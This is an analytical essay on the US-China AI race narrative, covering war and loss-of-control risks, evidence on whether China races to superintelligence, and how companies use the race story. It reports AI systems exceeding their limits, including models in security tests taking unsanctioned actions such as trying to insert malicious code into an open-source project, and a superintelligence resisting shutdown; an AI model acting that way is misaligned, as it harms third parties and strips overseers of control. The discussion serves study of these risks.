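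In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall and colleagues argue that a country that races risks being overtaken, starting a war or losing control of the AI. A race has at most one winner, and the United States can't be sure it will win. In their account, war could start without any country gaining a decisive advantage. Governments can count an opponent's planes and missiles, but they can't count AI, and tests of its abilities are imprecise. Two countries could therefore both believe they would win a war. One might already have lost without knowing it, if the other had secretly broken into its networks.

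Even where better AI does give a state power over others, that power can be hard to use. A state usually gets its way by threatening force, and a threat works only if the other side believes it. After Hiroshima, other states knew the atomic bomb worked, but a leader with a secret cyberweapon has to reveal something about it to be believed, and the opponent can then look for the flaw it exploits. If the leader keeps the weapon secret, the opponent may refuse to give in, and the two may fight a war the leader had hoped to avoid.

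### Who controls the winner's AI?

A superintelligence that could defeat every army would make its builder the ruler of the world only if the builder could direct it. Rendall and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning teaches a system what to do, but leaves its developers largely ignorant of why the system does it. Different goals can produce the same good behaviour in training and very different behaviour afterwards. A superintelligence could harm people without hating them, merely by using resources they need. Switching it off might be impossible, because almost any goal gives a system a reason to stay on.

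Current AI already exceeds its instructions at times. In the summer of 2026, the AI Security Institute found 19 cases in which Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took unsanctioned actions during hacking tests (Out-Law, *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*). The most serious was an attempt to insert malicious code into a real open-source project (Lagonsin, 2026, *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*). The institute knew of no real-world harm. It had reviewed 122 runs of seven models, which had internet access and ran with the filters against misuse switched off, so the conditions were much more permissive than in ordinary use. These incidents fall far short of an AI taking over a country, but a government that planned to rule through AI would be giving it similar work, with far more at stake and probably with fewer restrictions.

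Experts disagree about how likely a serious loss of control is. In the 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Rendall and colleagues also quote Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence and found it hard to be extremely confident either that such AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

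Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider a reasonable argument for racing, which is that slowing AI down might also slow safety research, because researchers learn most from the most capable systems and can use them in their work. They reply that much safety research consists of finding out whether a system is dangerous, which is of little use to a developer that competition keeps from stopping. A race also gives researchers less time to study each generation of AI, or to get help from it, before the next one arrives.

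Fast improvement helps a leader get far ahead but makes control harder. This is the tension between Amodei's two positions, and it affects how likely both premises are to hold together. Suppose that a fast takeoff and a slow one are equally likely. In the fast one, the leader has an 80% chance of getting far enough ahead and a 30% chance of keeping control. In the slow one, the chances are 10% and 90%. The averages are 45% and 60%, and multiplying these gives a 27% chance of both. The correct figure is about 17%, because the two rarely happen together. These numbers are invented, but anyone who estimates the premises separately and multiplies the results will make the same mistake.

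Humans could also lose control to AI systems that follow their instructions. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how competition could push people to hand one decision after another to such systems until people no longer govern in any meaningful sense. And if a small group inside a company or a government keeps the AI for itself, as Katzke and Futerman fear, that group would rule, and citizens of the country that came first would be subject to its power just like everyone abroad.

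## Is there a race, and who gains from saying so?

The winner-take-all argument assumes that AI development is a race with a finish line. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, by the University of Cambridge researchers Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), separated the dangers of an actual race from the dangers of telling people that there is one. The paper is dated 15 November 2017, eleven weeks after Putin's remark at a lesson in Yaroslavl, and it shared the best paper award at a 2018 conference on AI, ethics and society.

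Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted that talk of a race had some basis. Companies were competing for a small pool of talented researchers, and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI. But they worried that a race, or belief in one, could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely.

A race story can do harm when only one side is running. The scientists of the Manhattan Project thought they were racing Germany, but by 1942 the German army no longer expected to have an atomic bomb before the end of the war. The Americans built theirs anyway. Applied to the United States and China, the distinction looks roughly like this:

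| | A story about a race, true or not | An actual race |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Lawmakers drop rules for fear of helping the rival | Developers skip tests because the rival may finish first |
| Conflict | Each government sees the other's ordinary projects as threats | The side that is losing has a reason to attack |
| Cooperation | Politicians who propose talks look naive | Each side has secrets it can't afford to share |
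| What might help | Better evidence about what the rival is doing | An agreement that each side can check |

*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) argues that the race makes precautions and cooperation less likely "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality". That is probably true, but the remedy depends on whether the race is real. Good intelligence about China might be enough to reassure US officials if it isn't, but will worry them more if it is.

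### Where is the finish line?

The Intercept (2019) objected to calls for a national effort against China modelled on the space race, and asked, "Beat them at what, exactly?" It is hard to name an end point for AI as obvious as reaching the moon. Dan Wang, in the letter the Lowy Institute quotes, prefers to talk about winning "the AI future", because he sees no race with a clear end point "or a shiny medal for first place".

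A race could be more dangerous if nobody knows where the finish line is. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* quotes a warning that the only rule left in such a race is not to slow down and not to help anyone else speed up. Competitors who knew the finish was far off could pace themselves, but if they think it might be close, they have to go as fast as they can the whole way.

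A believer in the race can answer that the finish line is superintelligence, because it would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage. A critic must then either deny that such an advantage is possible, as Wang does, or accept that it may be possible and ask whether anyone is actually pursuing it.

In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, argues that going fast is not clearly good for the people said to be racing, even if they care only about themselves. She concedes that it sounds odd to deny there is a race when those people say they are racing, and compares it to pointing at chess champions who are playing aggressively and insisting that this isn't a chess tournament.

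In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson, 2026), the historian Niall Ferguson counts two "barely controlled" races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. He is describing behaviour, so he can be right even if neither race has a prize at the end.

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

In May 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. Its central claim, as quoted by Rendall and colleagues, is that the story that China is racing the United States to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

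Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim is narrower than his paper's title suggests. He disputes that China is trying to gain a decisive advantage through AI, but he thinks such an advantage is plausible. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025), a survey of expert opinion, quotes a passage in which he grants that AI might at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely and turn it into lasting global power.

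In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, a 2025 article for The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and the independent researcher Kristy Loke report that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent and consider current methods promising but probably not enough to reach it. China's top leaders have not made AGI a national priority. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke conclude that American companies are racing each other to AGI and using the idea of Chinese AGI as a justification.

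Much of the other evidence comes from Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an investigation by the journalist Yi-Ling Liu published in May 2026. It covers several kinds of evidence about the Chinese government:

- *The 2017 plan.* China's State Council set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. Liu dates American fears of losing an AI race to China from this plan.
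- *The AI+ Initiative.* China's most comprehensive AI strategy contains no reference to AGI or superintelligence. Like the Internet+ programme of 2015, it is about putting a technology to work across many industries, and its most urgent aims are to strengthen the economy and cope with an ageing population.
- *The 15th Five-Year Plan.* This plan, from March 2026, does include AGI, but only a promise to "explore development paths" for it.
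- *Computing power.* The government has made no concerted move to bring the country's chips together, a step that Liu considers necessary for any serious state project to build AGI.

The usual Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which sounds more like a useful tool than a new kind of mind. China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

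It is risky to infer much from what a government leaves out of its published plans. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. He was right, and the silence was his evidence. But Chinese AI developers have not gone silent. They publish papers and give away some of their best models, which is an odd thing to do for anyone who expects a monopoly on AI to bring lasting dominance. Rendall and colleagues likewise see nothing yet like the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. (A company that is behind has good commercial reasons to give its models away, though, and might stop if it took the lead.)

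Funding is harder to interpret. Liu points out that Zhipu AI, now known as Z.AI, has raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI, but the difference may reflect the companies' resources more than their aims. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that staking everything on computing power would make no sense for Chinese laboratories, because they have fewer advanced chips and less capital. Laboratories that are holding back for those reasons could change their minds if chips became cheaper.

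### What the case leaves out

The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. Amadori and colleagues also list Alibaba among the companies aiming for superintelligence, but the Bloomberg headline they cite says only that AGI is now the company's primary objective. Rendall and colleagues, who doubt that China is racing, cite an October 2025 NBC News report that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence.

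These ambitions matter because the American race is also mostly a race between companies. The United States has no Manhattan Project for AGI either. Trump's AI Action Plan is largely about exporting and using American technology, and one of his AI advisers, Sriram Krishnan, has dismissed predictions that AGI will arrive soon as harmful and more or less disproved, according to Transformer. The two governments' plans alone might suggest that neither country is racing to AGI. The difference is that American companies have far more money and chips.

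Chinese leaders talk about AI competitively. *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the law professor Gilad Abiri, collects examples. Xi told the Politburo in 2018 to "occupy the high ground" in critical AI technologies, and in April 2025 he called for China to master high-end chips. The computer scientist Gao Wen described AI in the party newspaper, People's Daily, as a "strategic commanding height" in the competition between major powers. These statements and Putin's 2017 remark make it hard to accept the view in the Stimson Center's *Beyond the Space Race* that the idea of an AI race is rooted in "Western notions of winner-takes-all capitalism".

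Abiri thinks the competition has also affected Chinese regulation. A 2023 draft of China's rules for generative AI would have required a licence for every service. The final version dropped this requirement and an accuracy standard that companies could not realistically have met, but it kept security assessments and the duty to uphold "core socialist values". This was a real concession to industry, but American companies would still not consider the rules light.

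None of Abiri's quotations mention superintelligence or a finish line. They support the claim that China wants to lead in AI, which Ó hÉigeartaigh doesn't deny, but not the stronger claim that it is racing towards permanent dominance. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, an anonymous Chinese expert similarly says that some people in China are interested in AGI, but that it does not drive the Party's policy or most investment.

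The most serious objection is that aims can change faster than anyone can respond. Aschenbrenner wrote in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that China "isn't at all out of the game yet". In another passage, which Amadori and colleagues quote, he considers what happens "if and when" the Communist Party mobilises for AGI. So he and Ó hÉigeartaigh may agree about what China was doing in 2024. Aschenbrenner is making a forecast, which evidence about China's present plans can't refute.

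Deciding to race would not in itself give China more chips, and it has only around a tenth of the world's AI computing power. "They might start racing" is also true of any capable country in any year. To justify racing now, the argument needs an estimate of how likely China is to start, how quickly it would catch up, and whether American racing makes China more likely to start.

### How companies have used the story

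American companies have brought up China in many arguments about other issues. The examples in the table come from Transformer, which took the first from a report in The New Yorker.

| When | Who | What they said about China | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sam Altman, to US intelligence officials | China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" | Billions in government funding for OpenAI |
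| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg, to the Senate | America would "fall behind Chinese competitors" | Few limits on technologies such as facial recognition |
| 2024 | A website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz | California's bill SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI" | The defeat of the bill |
| January 2025 | Alexandr Wang, in a newspaper advertisement | America was at risk of falling behind in an "AI War" | Support for a five-point plan |
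| March 2025 | OpenAI, in comments on the AI Action Plan | More than 30 mentions of China | Faster data-centre construction, more government use of AI, looser copyright rules |

Zuckerberg was testifying about the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. The scandal had nothing to do with China, but according to Abiri, Zuckerberg's notes for the hearing included the answer that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies, in case a senator proposed it. Two years earlier, he had gone jogging in Tiananmen Square while trying to win over the Chinese government.

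SB 1047 would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. Opponents invoked the AI race, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. But his main stated objection was that it singled out large models whether or not anyone used them for risky purposes, so the veto doesn't prove that the race argument worked.

Wang's full-page advertisement, "America Must Win the AI War," appeared in The Washington Post the day after Trump's inauguration. His company, Scale AI, had won a $249 million deal with the Defense Department in 2022, and he had told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Within a few months, he had also co-written *Superintelligence Strategy*, which warns that a bid for an AI monopoly would provoke sabotage. He can hold both views, since *Superintelligence Strategy*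 also calls for the United States to compete, but the advertisement did not include the warning.

OpenAI's comments on the Action Plan cite China in support of every proposal, though there are good arguments for and against building power stations or relaxing copyright that don't involve China. According to Lawfare, American superiority in AI may be worth something "on the margin", but the race frame turns that benefit into an imperative, so nobody has to weigh it against the drawbacks.

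Companies have also made winner-take-all claims to investors. Amadori and colleagues quote a 2023 pitch deck in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". The prediction has partly held up, since the same few American companies still lead, but Chinese developers have so far stayed within months of them.

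### The argument against regulation

Abiri calls the idea that a country should give up safety rules to win the race the "Regulation Sacrifice". He argues that it depends on three assumptions:

1. Moving faster gives a country a lead that lasts.
2. Regulation slows AI developers down a great deal.
3. The lead is worth more to national security than the safety rules were.

The list shows that a race alone is not enough to justify dropping safety rules. If rivals catch up within months, a country that drops its rules gains only a few months' lead and still faces the danger. Abiri therefore thinks the policy fails even for someone who cares only about national security.

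Abiri's case is strongest for ordinary competition. If AI capabilities are close to a sudden takeoff, a few months' lead could matter a great deal, and the first assumption might hold. His evidence on the second assumption is also indirect, since much of the research on how regulation affects innovation is about environmental rules. Those findings may not apply to AI, because car makers had decades to adapt to pollution standards and an AI company may release several models in a year.

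Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, sorted 15 hours of testimony from six Senate hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024 into themes. Senators repeated three themes that industry witnesses had introduced: AI will bring enormous benefits, its development is inevitable, and American companies are building it in line with American values. Leach calls the last theme "AI nationalism".

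Senators tended to drop the qualifications when they repeated witnesses' claims. Altman said that OpenAI's systems could not yet help cure cancer, but he hoped that later ones would. At the next hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". Several experts had requested a pause in AI development, but Blumenthal said that he didn't think it would happen, because there was a gold rush.

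Leach gives examples of each theme without counting how often it came up, so the study doesn't show how much of the testimony was about competition with China. The share of industry witnesses is also unclear. Leach puts it at ten of sixteen, but 21 people testified, and ten of 21 would be slightly less than half. Two of the witnesses, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed the letter asking for a pause.

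Invoking the race doesn't always persuade lawmakers, either. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. The ban's supporters warned that the United States would lose to China without it, but the Senate removed the ban from the bill by 99 votes to 1.

### Who benefits, and is it true?

Evidence that companies profit from the race story is not evidence that it is false. A burglar-alarm salesman gains from warning you about burglars in your street, but his warning may still be true.

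A claim is weaker evidence when the speaker gains from making it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that you think there is a 30% chance that China is racing to superintelligence. A lobbyist who needs the story has a 95% chance of telling you that China is racing if it is true, and a 90% chance if it is false. Hearing it from the lobbyist should raise your estimate only to about 31%. An analyst with nothing to gain has an 80% chance of saying it if it is true and a 20% chance if it is false, so hearing it from the analyst instead should raise your estimate from 30% to about 63%. Neither claim should lower your estimate. The sensible response to a speaker with a stake in the claim is to look for evidence that doesn't depend on them.

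Altman's 2017 claim about a Chinese Manhattan Project did badly on that test. One of the intelligence officials who heard it later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". An intelligence official is better placed than most people to find out whether such a project exists, so this conclusion counts against the claim itself as well as Altman's motives.

Self-interest and sincere belief are also hard to tell apart. Aschenbrenner started an investment fund that now manages more than $1.5 billion and invests in energy, chips and data centres, so he gains if people believe him. But someone who honestly expected AGI by 2027 would make the same investments. Rendall and colleagues suspect that some promoters of the race story believe it and others exaggerate on purpose.

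The critics have interests of their own. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which also pays for the centre where Liu is a resident journalist. Coefficient Giving works to reduce catastrophic risks, including those from AI, so it has reason to welcome an article against racing. But according to Transformer, Coefficient Giving has also funded CSET and RAND, whose ideas helped shape the Biden administration's policy of slowing China down, and once gave OpenAI $30 million.

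The critics also draw on one another's work. Liu's article builds on a paper she wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, Coleman Snell and Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim, and Rendall and colleagues cite both that paper and *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. Their shared conclusion therefore reflects fewer independent judgements than it seems to. The Chinese plans are better evidence, since anyone can check whether they contain a target for AGI.

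### How a false story could come true

Transformer calls the race story a possible "self-fulfilling prophecy". It could work like this:

1. Americans come to believe that China is racing to superintelligence, although it isn't.
2. The United States speeds up, cuts off China's chips and announces that it wants dominance.
3. Chinese officials conclude that the United States is racing, and that those among them who argued for caution were wrong.
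4. China starts a crash programme.
5. Americans point to the programme as proof that they were right from the start.

In the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe, a story can lead a government to race just by changing what it believes about its rival. With their scores, a government that thinks its rival has a 50% chance of holding back expects a score of 5 from holding back and 1.5 from racing, so it holds back. If a story persuades it that the chance is only 5%, the expected scores become 0.5 and 1.05, and it races.

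But if winning alone is worth more than mutual restraint, as advocates of racing think, both countries will race whatever they believe about each other. Claims that there is a race could then make it start sooner, but they could not cause it. Whether such claims are self-fulfilling therefore depends, like the rest of the argument, on the disputed value of winning.

The "missile gap" of the late 1950s is a partial precedent. American politicians and air force officers warned that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles, and some of them expected to gain votes or budgets from saying so. By 1961 it was clear that the Soviet Union had only a handful of long-range missiles. The United States built about a thousand anyway, and the Soviet Union then built more, overtaking it around 1970. The American missiles were one reason for the Soviet buildup, and the Soviet leaders' humiliation in the Cuban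 missile crisis was another. Warnings about a nonexistent gap had therefore helped to start an arms race.

There is little direct evidence of the same process in AI. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when the White House released its Action Plan. A Chinese participant said that the plan's opening line about "global dominance" made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. This remark fits the third step, but it is only one person's comment at one meeting.

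Critics who warn that talk of an AI race could be self-fulfilling also have to explain why the race has taken so long to start. CNAS's *Killer Apps* already warned in 2019 that the arms-race story "introduces significant new risks". If Americans have been telling that story since 2017 and China was still not racing to superintelligence in 2026, then either the story influences Beijing less than the critics fear, or Chinese leaders did not take superintelligence seriously enough to be frightened by it.

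The latter is plausible, and it would make the next few years more dangerous than the last nine. Chinese advisers who doubt that AGI is near have no reason to panic when Americans say they are racing towards it. They might react very differently once AI is visibly speeding up its own development. But the story has not made talks impossible. In May 2026 the two governments were considering official discussions about AI, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Transformer cites. In November, Trump, Xi and Putin discussed the dangers of AI in Shenzhen.

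If China begins a crash programme, it will be hard to know whether Aschenbrenner foresaw it or helped to cause it. The timing would be a clue, since a programme that followed an American announcement would look more like a reaction than one that followed a breakthrough in a Chinese laboratory. The best evidence would be the Chinese leaders' discussions, but outsiders may have to wait decades to read them.
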